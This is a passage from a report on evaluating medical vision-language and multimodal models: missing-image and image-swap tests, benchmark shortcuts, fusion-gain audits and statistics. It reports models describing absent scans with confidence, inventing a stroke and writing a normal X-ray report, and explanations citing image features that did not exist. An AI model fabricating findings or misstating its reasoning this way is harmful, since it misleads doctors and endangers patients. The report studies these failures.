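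In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which is the honest answer when the image is missing. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, so it seems to have ruled out "Unknown" and chosen among the other options. Random guessing would improve about as much, from 20% to 25%, with four options instead of five.

In 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues read this as a sign that the models had learnt to pair familiar images with answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. The accuracy figures do not show whether the models kept the original diagnosis, which would suggest that they ignored the new image, or chose a third disease, which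 would suggest that they misread it.

In the last test, asking models to reason step by step on about 100 questions lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. When the researchers read the explanations, they found correct answers supported by image features that did not exist. A fluent description of an X-ray is therefore poor evidence that the model used the X-ray.

Gu and colleagues also combine the results into a single robustness score, which evaluators should treat with caution because it counts a drop in accuracy when the image is removed as fragility. A model that relies on the image, as it should, therefore gets a lower score.

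### Diagnoses from images that were never there

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University also removed the images, but examined what the models wrote as well as their scores. They use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an absent image that shows no sign of doubt. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them with no image attached. On average, models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing image more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

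When asked about an MRI scan that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke and gave its location in the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that was also missing, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

To see which diseases models invent when no image is attached, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose an ECG, a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a microscope slide and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the common answers, but the model named a disease more often overall. The frequent inventions included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers told the model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably made it more likely to name a disease. But hospital software could easily send such a message after an upload fails.

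An invented normal result can be just as dangerous. GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report, with no acute abnormality, when it had been given no X-ray. For the woman with chest pain, such a report could falsely reassure a doctor. The researchers found that models pointed out the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces that other software uses. Adding a message that falsely mentioned an attachment removed most of that difference. A hospital can easily check for this fault by sending requests without images through its own software and counting how often the model reports that the image is missing.

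### High scores without images

The Stanford team then ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without images. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the medical benchmarks were among the most vulnerable to being answered this way.

This measure, the mirage score, is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, and it is not adjusted for guessing. A model that scores 70% with images on a yes-or-no benchmark would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, for a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both figures lowers the mirage score to 53%, which is still high for a benchmark meant to test the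 use of images.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions without the X-rays. On ReXVQA's private test questions, this text-only model scored higher than all the leading multimodal models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before.

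The small model had learnt patterns linking ReXVQA's questions to their answers, and the test set contained the same patterns. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 sample questions, so their lower score does not show who reads X-rays better. A high score on ReXVQA, even one above the radiologists', is therefore not enough to show that a model can read an X-ray.

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers have often told a model that the image is missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues showed that this check misses some of those questions. Without images, GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when told to guess than when the prompt implied that an image was there. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when the prompt implies an image, though their experiments do not show what happens inside the model.

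### Removing the compromised questions

The Stanford team's remedy is B-Clean. Researchers first run every model they want to compare on the whole benchmark without images or any warning. They then delete each question that at least one model got right, and test all the models with images on the rest. An optional extra step trains a text-only model to find further giveaways. B-Clean left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MMMU-Pro (general academic subjects):

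| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Some of the deleted questions are sound. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Deleting those questions leaves a smaller, harder set, which explains part of the fall in scores.

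The new scores cover only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so its 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM is roughly the share of those questions it got right once it had the image. On MicroVQA the share was only 15.4%, which is lower than random guessing would score. This can happen because the text of these questions tends to lead the model to a wrong option, and adding the image rarely changed its answer.

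B-Clean also changed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks. The new gaps are one or two points over roughly 500 questions, so the new order could easily be due to chance. The scores apply only to the models being compared, because adding a fourth model would remove more questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean for ranking models, not for measuring absolute ability.

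### What accuracy without the image proves

High accuracy without images shows that a benchmark is a weak test of image reading, but it doesn't show how a model uses images when it has them. Suppose a doctor answers 70 of 100 questions from the written descriptions alone and 90 after seeing the images. The text was enough for 70 questions, and the images made the difference in 20. The same interpretation applies to a model with the same scores.

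The 13 points that GPT-5 gained from the images on the NEJM questions are evidence that it used them. The other 68 points are not evidence either way, because the model may have looked at those images and found that they agreed with the text, or it may have ignored them. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues more formally, the output alone is not enough to tell whether a model ignored an image it received. Researchers can compare its answers with and without the image, but the answers would also be the same if the text and the image pointed to the same disease.

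A better test keeps the text fixed and changes the image. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 questions. A model that ignored the images entirely would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it followed the new image in about half the cases. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) applies the same method to chest X-rays on a larger scale.

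The replaced options are even stronger evidence that GPT-5 uses images. When all four wrong options came from other questions, it scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it, and only the image can explain that 71-point gap. García-Hidalgo's exam results also suggest that models use images. The models did worse on questions with images than on the rest, but the shortfall was much smaller when they received the images than when they did not. Asadi and colleagues themselves write, "We do not claim that models never use images."

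The gains from one generation of models to the next also look real. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 66.3% on the 175 questions that need the image, and from 41.7% to 51.7% on the 40 questions with swapped images. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall after the image swap, but only because it was already low on the originals, at 36.7%, so a small drop does not show that a model is better. GPT-5's 35 additional correct answers out of 175 are a large improvement, although Gu and colleagues call the overall gains modest.

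Newer models also did better in the study of diagnostic reasoning by Arya Rao and colleagues. Their hospital group, Mass General Brigham, reported scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, on a scale the researchers devised.

### Combining many kinds of evidence

MEDSYN comes closer to a doctor's task than single-image questions do. Each case has on average about eight images and four kinds of evidence, such as CT scans, laboratory tables, microscope slides and ECGs. The models first write a list of possible diagnoses and later choose the final one from a set of options. Chen and colleagues compared 18 models with two senior physicians on the 398 cases in English:

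| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6% | 60.5% |
| o3 | 86.2% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 64.6% |

The best models were more likely than the physicians to include the correct disease in their list of possible diagnoses, but less likely to choose it as the final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are good at generating possible diagnoses but poor at weighing the evidence to choose between them.

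The design of the benchmark probably widens this gap. GPT-5 generated the wrong options, so they are diseases that a closely related model treats as plausible, and the researchers then removed patterns that had helped models pick the right one. Nobody made similar adjustments to make the options harder for physicians. Rao's group found instead that models do better on the final diagnosis than on the list. Part of the disagreement may arise because MEDSYN counts a list as correct if it contains the true diagnosis, which is easier than listing everything a doctor should rule out.

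Another MEDSYN experiment measured how much of the difficulty lies in the images by replacing each one with a text version of the findings that specialists had drawn from it. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the final choice rose from 60.5% to 75.1%, and o3's from 64.1% to 75.4%.

More text did not always improve accuracy. Three small open models became more accurate when Chen and colleagues removed the history and examination findings. The history often fits several diseases, and these models seem to have given it too much weight compared with the scans. The experiment did not include the large commercial models.

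### Selected images and whole scans

Most benchmarks show a model one or a few flat images that somebody has already chosen. A CT scan of the woman's aorta would have perhaps several hundred slices, and only some would show the tear. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), tests how much difference it makes to choose the images beforehand.

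RadM-Bench has 360 teaching cases from Eurorad, a public European website, and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital that has not published them. Ten models each had to list five diagnoses in order for each case. Two radiologists gave every diagnosis between 0 and 3 points for completeness. They multiplied the points by a weight that fell from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and the highest result was the model's score for that case. For instance, a complete diagnosis in second place earned 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

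Every model averaged below 1.5 in both sets. On the hospital cases, o3 scored 0.59 from the history alone and 0.79 when it also saw slices a radiologist had selected. With the fuller scan in place of those slices, it scored 0.72 at the higher of two sampling rates and 0.68 at the lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from the selected slices, going from 0.54 to 0.79, but with the fuller scan at the higher rate it scored 0.54 again, even though it received far more image data than with the selected slices.

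At the higher rate, all eight models that could process the full scans did worse on them than on the selected slices, for which a radiologist had already found the abnormality. The models still had some help with the full scans in RadM-Bench, because a radiologist chose the contrast settings. However, the researchers converted the scans to compressed video, and the models might have scored higher with a more suitable format.

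### Public questions and private cases

RadM-Bench's two sources also allow a rough check for contamination. With the selected images, o3 scored 1.14 on the public teaching cases and 0.79 on the private hospital cases, and the other three commercial models also scored lower on the hospital cases. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the two sets differ in many other ways. Rare diseases made up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the hospital cases. The hospital cases also had fewer images, and their histories were in Chinese.

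To test whether language was responsible, the researchers translated the histories into English. All ten models then scored lower, probably because the translation lost information, so the Chinese text does not seem to have been the problem. Two large Chinese open models improved on the hospital cases, including InternVL3-78B, which rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The researchers could not rule out that its developers had trained it on similar Chinese hospital data. A private test set lowers the risk of contamination, but it can still favour models trained on data from similar patients.

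In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided public cases by collecting 203 new ones, all bone, joint and sports injuries, from eight Chinese hospitals. The best models scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions but barely 60% when they had to write a diagnosis or treatment plan from the full record. Some of the multiple-choice questions came from official exam banks, so the two tests differed in both source and answer format, and the gap cannot be attributed to either alone. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

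Testing models on new exams is another way to avoid this problem. García-Hidalgo used the Spanish exams within months of their publication, so there is little chance that the models had trained on them. But all 12 model configurations got 81% of the questions right, so the exams hardly distinguished between the strongest models. Questions that were hard for human candidates were often not hard for the models (the correlation was 0.40). A doctor who scores 95% has probably also mastered the easier skills that the exam doesn't test, but it is much less safe to assume this of a model.

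### Clinical notes instead of exam questions

*BRIDGE* (2025) measures how well language models handle the text doctors write in practice. Its 87 tasks come from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages and include triage, diagnosis, assigning billing codes and extracting facts from notes. BRIDGE contains no images, so it provides evidence only about how multimodal models handle text.

Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the best of 95 models scored 44.8% on BRIDGE, while top models reach about 92 on medical exams. The two scores are not directly comparable, because an exam question has a handful of options, whereas a note may need one billing code out of thousands. A score of 44.8% therefore does not mean that the model would mislead doctors more than half the time. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to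 treat an exam score as a measure of how well a model reads a triage nurse's notes. The public BRIDGE leaderboard had grown to 107 models by June 2026.

### Results from current models

The models in these tests date from 2024 to early 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of Microsoft's stress tests, the Mirage experiments, MEDSYN or RadM-Bench on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Scores have very likely risen since, but it is harder to guess whether the new models still invent details of missing images, or whether they can now find the important slice in a full scan.

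One small test from October 2026, *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026), does cover the two newer models. It used 200 skin lesions from a public dataset, with an ordinary photograph and a magnified one of each. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, and there were six possible answers. The models had little information besides the images, so the text shortcuts described above could hardly help them.

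GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly diagnosed 84 and 85 of the lesions, about 42% each. Lynch had also trained an image network, which Google first published in 2015, on public skin images for about twenty minutes, and it got 125 right (62%). Both newer models mistook an early melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth and advised that the patient could go home.

The old network had the advantage of being trained on this specific task. The lesions were also harder to diagnose than those in an ordinary clinic, because even the benign ones had worried a doctor enough to order a biopsy. The test covers one specialty and 200 lesions, but the 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

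## Measuring what each data source adds

A hospital considering a model that uses X-rays, blood results and patient histories needs to know how much each source improves diagnostic accuracy. Most developers of fusion models report a gain in accuracy, but its size depends heavily on the simpler model they chose for comparison.

### Comparing with the strongest single source

A fair comparison takes five steps:

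1. Set aside test patients who have every modality.
2. Train a separate model on each modality, using the same training patients and as much tuning as the combined model gets. Blanking out the other inputs of the combined model is not a substitute, because that model never had to manage with one source.
3. Score all the models on the same test patients.
4. Subtract the AUROC of the strongest single-source model from that of the combined model.
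5. Put a confidence interval on the difference.

As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to identify chest-pain patients who have a serious cardiovascular cause:

| Model | AUROC | Gain of the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Laboratory values only | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| History only | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| All three combined | 0.88 | |

A developer who compared the combined model only with the image model could truthfully report a gain of 0.08. But a hospital could get three quarters of that gain from the patient history alone.

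To measure what the X-ray adds, the developer still has to train another model on the history and laboratory values together, because the 0.02 doesn't isolate the X-ray's contribution. If that model reaches 0.875, the X-ray adds only 0.005 to what the hospital can achieve with the data it already has.

The single-source models also have to be good ones. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compares two systems, MedFuse and MedCertAIn, that predict whether hospital patients will get worse. Both use chest X-rays and electronic health records:

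| AUROC | MedFuse | MedCertAIn |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.615 | 0.632 |
| Health records only | 0.760 | 0.825 |
| Both | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| Gain over the X-ray model | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| Gain over the records model | 0.059 | 0.010 |

MedCertAIn's records-only model is better than MedFuse's combined model, so most of the 0.059 that MedFuse gained from the X-rays was available from the records. The X-rays helped MedCertAIn more on a measure that lets a model abstain when it is uncertain, where the combined model scored 0.857 and the records-only model 0.807.

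### A confidence interval for the gain

A gain of 0.02 in AUROC may be due to chance, and the usual way to check is a paired bootstrap. If the test set has 200 patients, a program draws 200 at random, putting each one back after drawing, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the AUROC of both models on this sample and records the difference. After 2,000 rounds, the range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

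The method is paired because both models are scored on the same resampled patients each time. A group that happens to contain many difficult patients lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that shared effect:

variance of the gain = variance of AUROC₁ + variance of AUROC₂ − 2 × covariance

The confidence interval for the gain of 0.02 runs from about −0.02 to 0.06 if the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8. Resampling patients separately for each model would wrongly widen it to between −0.07 and 0.11. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so 200 patients are too few to show that the combined model is better. With 2,000 patients, the interval would be about 0.01 to 0.03.

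Many papers instead report a separate interval for each model, which can mislead readers. With 2,000 patients, those intervals would be about 0.84 to 0.88 for the history model and 0.86 to 0.90 for the combined model. They overlap even though the paired interval excludes zero.

The bootstrap accounts only for chance differences in which patients are in the test set. Retraining a network from a different random start also changes its score, so developers should repeat the training a few times. An interval from one hospital does not show whether the gain would hold at another, so external validation is needed to test that.

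### The Feng audit

Feng, who found no prospective evaluation in 177 multimodal studies, also examined how the researchers measured the gain from combining data sources. The October 2026 audit covers 81 studies from an earlier systematic review and 96 from a random sample of newer PubMed records. For each study, Feng compared the main combined model with the strongest single-source model reported.

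The combined model did better in about 89% of studies. Among the 127 studies that reported AUROC for both models, the median gain was 0.042, and half of the gains lay between 0.020 and 0.100. The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only model had an AUROC of 0.26, much worse than guessing.

The median test set had about 217 patients in the older studies and 150 in the newer ones. With the sample size and correlation assumed in the bootstrap example, an interval around a gain of 0.042 would barely exclude zero. Fewer than half of the studies reported any uncertainty for the gain itself, such as an interval or a paired test.

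Feng calls a comparison complete if every source has its own separately trained model, scored on the same test set. The average gain was 0.046 in the studies with a complete comparison and 0.080 in the others. After adjustment for test-set size, period and external validation, the difference was 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056). The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, and an analysis based on medians gave a similar difference, but its confidence interval included zero.

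Feng's calculation within 78 studies with complete comparisons is more convincing. It estimates the gain each study would have reported without a model trained on its strongest source. The average rose from 0.046 to 0.108, although the patients and combined models were the same. Comparing each combined model with a model trained on just one source, picked at random, would have raised the average gain by 0.035, almost exactly the gap between the two groups of studies.

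The comparison a study leaves out is often an easy one, against a model that uses only structured clinical data such as age and blood results. That model was the strongest single-source model, or tied for strongest, in 27 of the 60 studies that included one.

Gains were also smaller when the strongest single source was already good:

| AUROC of strongest single source | Studies | Median gain | Median share of the remaining distance to 1 |
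|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or lower | 16 | 0.127 | 32% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 45 | 0.046 | 20% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 48 | 0.042 | 28% |
| Above 0.90 | 18 | 0.023 | 38% |

The last column shows why small gains near the top of the scale can matter. Raising AUROC from 0.92 to 0.95 removes more than a third of the remaining ranking errors, so readers need to see the comparator's AUROC as well as the gain.

The share of complete comparisons fell from 69% in the older studies to an estimated 46% in the newer ones, even though training one more model on data the researchers already hold takes little extra work. Some of the incomplete studies had a reasonable design that added a new source to an established clinical model. This shows a hospital whether the new source improves that model, but not whether the new source alone would have done as well as the two combined.

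An estimated 22% of studies assessed whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm, mostly with decision-curve analysis. Only 12% reported the uncertainty of a gain and also confirmed the gain on outside data. Yet 84% of the older studies and an estimated 88% of the newer ones claimed that the model could be clinically useful or would improve care. Most of these claims were hedged, along the lines of "may support clinical decisions", but 4% of the older studies and an estimated 14% of the newer ones stated outright that the model would improve care.

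Such claims appeared in 32% of studies that ran a decision-curve analysis and 7% of those that did not. Authors seem to treat this analysis as evidence about patients, although it only uses old records to estimate what would happen if doctors followed the model.

### How far to trust the audit

Feng coded all the studies alone, so the coding may contain errors or be consistently too lenient or too strict. A second reviewer independently recoded 36 of the studies. Both reviewers judged 35 of these eligible, and they agreed on whether the comparison was complete in 33 of the 35.

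A language model, GPT-5.6, screened the titles and abstracts of the 926 newer records. To guard against its mistakes, Feng also sampled the records it had rejected. However, only five eligible studies came from the largest rejected group, and each counts as about 17 studies in the estimates. Without this weighting, the share of newer studies with complete comparisons rises from 46% to 52%, still well below 69%.

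The main search covered only PubMed. Feng estimated that a second database, Embase, would add about 73 eligible studies. When a sample of these was included, the share of newer studies meeting each standard of evidence changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, but the rise in claims of improved care was no longer statistically significant.

Fewer than half of the studies were about diagnosis. Most of the others predicted how a disease would progress or respond to treatment, so the 0.042 is only a rough guide to what a diagnostic model might gain. The audit also excluded papers that had no single-source comparison, which makes the field look somewhat more careful than it is.

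### Earlier reviews of multimodal gains

*Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 432 papers on deep learning models and reported an average gain of 6.2 percentage points in AUROC, calculated from 48 papers, three or four for each organ system. A 2022 review by Kline and colleagues reported an average gain of 6.4 points.

These figures are averages, which a few very large gains pull up, so they look higher than Feng's median of 0.042. Feng's average was 0.061, or 6.1 points. A developer should expect a gain nearer 0.04 than 0.06.

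Schouten and colleagues found that 72% of the papers they reviewed reported an improvement over a single-source model, 5% found no notable improvement and 22% made no comparison. In 82% of the papers, researchers validated the model only on data from the same source as the training data. They rarely tested the gains for statistical significance, so some of the reported improvements are probably noise.

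The older studies in Feng's audit come from *Are multimodal algorithms better in cardiovascular medicine?* (Benani, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers twelve specialties despite its title. Of its 97 studies, 91% favored the combined model, with a median gain of 0.04. An earlier version, *Is Multimodal Better?*, rated 41% of the studies at high risk of bias and warned that positive results may be over-represented. Benani's and Feng's medians agree, but this is weak confirmation because the two sets of studies overlap.

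### When a second source adds little

Whether a second data source helps depends on how much the first already shows. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) reports tests on data from patients with lung or kidney cancer, many with incomplete records. Adding scans and gene activity to the clinical data gave small, inconsistent gains. The clinical data included the tumour's stage, which summarises much of what a scan shows. When the researchers withheld the key clinical predictors, the other sources partly made up for the loss.

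Adding a second data source can also worsen a model's performance. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the combined model beat the best single source on some cancer tasks, matched it on others and did worse on the rest. The worse results probably occurred because one source carried most of the information and the other mainly added noise.

By contrast, in *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a model that combined doctors' notes with structured data such as laboratory values predicted death in patients with heart failure significantly better than both the best notes-only model and the best structured-data model. The researchers were right to compare it with the best single-source models and used a paired test, but the test had only five pairs of results, one for each part of the data they held out in turn.

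In I³LUNG, an international project on advanced lung cancer, a gain appeared in one test but not in the next. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, tried to predict which patients would benefit from immunotherapy, a prognostic task rather than a diagnostic one. Only 339 of the 2,075 patients in their main analysis had all four kinds of data (clinical and blood data, CT scans, tissue slides and genetic tests).

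Researchers compared each combined model with a clinical model on the same patients. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, adding scans and slides raised the AUROC for two-year survival from 0.60 to 0.72 (paired test, *p* = 0.016). But the improvements were not consistent in patients set aside for a final test.

The final test set may have had too few patients with complete data to show a real gain. Prelaj and colleagues also tried many combinations of sources, outcomes and patient groups, so some of the gains in cross-validation could have arisen by chance. They call the benefit of the extra sources uncertain.

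### A combined model that neglected the images

Standard training can leave a combined model unable to use one of its inputs. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniMod*, demonstrated this on two tasks. One was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, from a chest X-ray and its radiology report. The other was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from a photograph of the back of the eye and clinical notes. They adapted the same open vision-language model in several ways, each time training on 7,000 patient samples and testing on 2,000:

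| AUROC | Pleural effusion | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| Text only | 0.961 | 0.814 |
| Standard combined model | 0.908 | 0.716 |
| UniMod | 0.966 | 0.850 |

The standard combined model was worse than the text-only model on both tasks, and on glaucoma it was worse than the image-only model too. Standard training corrects only the final answer, so when that answer is easy to predict from the text, training does little to improve the part of the model that processes the image.

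For pleural effusion, the combined model's image branch had an AUROC of 0.33 on its own, so it usually ranked patients without the condition above those with it. The text branch scored 0.91. A model trained on the X-rays alone scored 0.909, so the X-rays did not cause the image branch's low score.

This is why the single-source models need to be trained separately. A developer who used 0.33 as the image-only result would report that adding text raised the AUROC by 0.58. But the combined model's AUROC was no higher than that of the separately trained image model, and it was 0.053 lower than the text model's.

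The researchers train UniMod, their alternative, to answer from the image alone, from the text alone and from both, and correct all three answers. Two further training terms make the model's internal representations more similar for the same patient's image and text, and for patients with the same diagnosis. UniMod scored 0.036 higher than the text-only model on glaucoma, which is unlikely to be chance with 2,000 test samples. The 0.005 gain on pleural effusion could be chance.

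The radiology reports in the effusion task leak information about the diagnosis. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned effusion or pleural fluid, but the remaining sentences still reflect what the radiologist saw, which probably explains the text-only score of 0.961. *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a text-only model reached 0.979 on the findings section of radiology reports.

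The UniMod experiment is therefore good evidence of how training can go wrong. It tells us little about how much a hospital would gain from combining these sources, partly because each dataset came from a single institution. The same training fault could occur with the triage notes of the woman with chest pain if the nurses who wrote the training records often noted the diagnosis they suspected.

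### Testing with a source missing

Patient records often lack at least one of the inputs. *MoE-Health* (2025) reports that only 37.4% of the admissions in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records from Boston, had every type of data the researchers wanted to use.

Developers usually exclude every patient with a missing modality, as Schouten and colleagues found in 69% of papers. The reported accuracy then applies only to patients whose doctors ordered every test, and these patients may be sicker or harder to diagnose than the rest.

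Few developers test what happens when a whole source is absent. Feng found such a test in 3 of the 81 older studies and 9 of the 96 newer ones. To run it, an evaluator removes one modality at a time from the test patients' data and scores the finished model again. The result should be about as good as that of a model trained without that modality. Gu, Lin and colleagues published the figures needed for this comparison on glaucoma:

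| Available at testing | Standard combined model | UniMod | Model trained on that source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.716 | 0.850 | |
| Text only | 0.703 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| Image only | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.734 |

UniMod performed almost as well as the single-source models. The standard model scored about 0.11 lower than they did in both cases, so a clinic using it without the photographs would have been better off with a text-only model. If a combined model fails this test, the simplest remedy is software that switches to the matching single-source model whenever an input is missing.

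Removing inputs from complete records is not a sufficient evaluation, because it does not reproduce the reasons data are missing, such as a doctor deciding that a medical test was unnecessary. An evaluator should also score the model on patients who never had the test and report those results separately.

How the software records a missing value also matters. Some developers fill the gap with the average, others with zero or −1. A missing troponin recorded as zero would look like a reassuring result, so the evaluator should check that the hospital's software marks missing tests the same way the training data did.

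### The cost and delay of another test

Some inputs require no extra tests. The woman with chest pain would have an ECG, an X-ray and a troponin test whether or not the hospital used a model. But if a combined model requires a test that doctors would not otherwise order, the gain from adding that test has to justify ordering it.

Feng found that only three of the 177 studies quantified the cost or burden of acquiring the added data source. None of the 97 studies that Benani and colleagues reviewed included an economic evaluation.

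The AUROC can be used to estimate roughly how many more ill patients the combined model finds. In the invented example, the AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.88. If the scores of ill and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity at a specificity of 0.90 rises from about 0.60 to 0.65. If 80 of every 1,000 patients are ill, the combined model finds 52 of them instead of 48.

Making those four extra diagnoses requires giving the additional test to all 1,000 patients, or 250 tests per extra diagnosis. At $150 a test, each extra diagnosis costs $37,500, not counting side effects, staff time and the follow-up of incidental findings. That might be worth paying to detect an aortic dissection, but not a mild pneumonia that would soon become obvious anyway.

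A hospital could reduce testing costs by first running the model that doesn't need the extra test on everyone, then ordering the test only for patients with uncertain scores. That strategy needs its own evaluation, because the test may be less informative in those patients than in all patients.

The delay in getting a data source can matter more than its cost. A result can't help a doctor choose between a CT scan and discharge if it arrives after the doctor has had to decide. If the extra source is the CT scan of the aorta itself, a radiologist can usually make the diagnosis from the images, which leaves little for the model to predict.

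Other information also becomes available during the wait. Suppose the single-source model gives its estimate at ten o'clock, but the combined model needs a test result that arrives at noon. By noon the doctor will also have a second troponin value and will know whether the pain has moved or eased. Evaluators should therefore compare the combined model with a simpler model that also uses this newer information.

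## Finding failures: unread images, misleading text and false confidence

Two models can have the same accuracy on the same patients but fail in different ways. One might misread faint findings, while the other repeats whatever diagnosis the notes suggest. An evaluator can tell them apart by changing one thing in a case, asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes when it should. Earlier sections described two tests of this kind, sending requests without an image and removing a whole modality.

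Each test needs a control, which is a similar change that should not affect the answer. A black rectangle over the diseased part of an X-ray might change a model's answer just because X-rays don't normally contain black rectangles. A rectangle over a healthy part shows how often that happens. The control also helps to account for lucky guesses. Researchers usually start from cases the model got right, some by guessing, and almost any change to the input can change a guessed answer.

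### Swapping the X-ray

The simplest test of whether a model uses the image is to keep the question and swap the image, as Microsoft's researchers did with 40 journal questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, an audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, applied this test to 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. In one version, the new X-ray came from another patient with the same label for the finding, so a sound model should keep its answer. In the other, the new X-ray had the opposite label, so the answer should reverse.

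The audit covered eight systems, of which five took both images and text. The table shows roughly what share of each model's correct answers changed after each swap, calculated from the audit's results for men and women:

| Model | Same label | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 19% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23% | 53% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
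| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 18% | 60% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered Yes whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often after either swap, so it was reacting to the new image but not to the finding. The remaining models used the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new image called for the opposite answer.

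Reliance on text does not explain all of that half. RAD-DINO never receives the question's wording and still kept 40% of its answers, because a model that interprets X-rays poorly will often misread the new one too.

Lotfinia and colleagues also ran two language models without any images, as a baseline. One scored 55.3% on the full set, higher than two of the multimodal models. It answered Yes to nearly every question about whether a finding was present, so it scored 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present. Gemma-4-26B, the best multimodal model, scored 68.8% on the full set. On the questions that need the image, its balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and a model that always answers Yes scores 50%.

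These figures replace earlier ones that readers may still come across. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, covered nine systems and found that three ignored the image, one was unstable and five used the image selectively. There, a text-only model came within 5.7 points of the best multimodal one and was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist. In the revised version, three of the eight systems ignore the image, but two of those are the language models that never received one. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

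Comparing a model with radiologists can mislead when every image contains the finding. On a second reading set of 80 such X-rays, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering Yes, while the three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

The audit used only open-weight models and shrank the X-rays to 224 pixels square, so large commercial models given sharper images may do better. The swap requires only a model's answers, so a hospital can run it on a commercial product.

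### Hiding or erasing the finding

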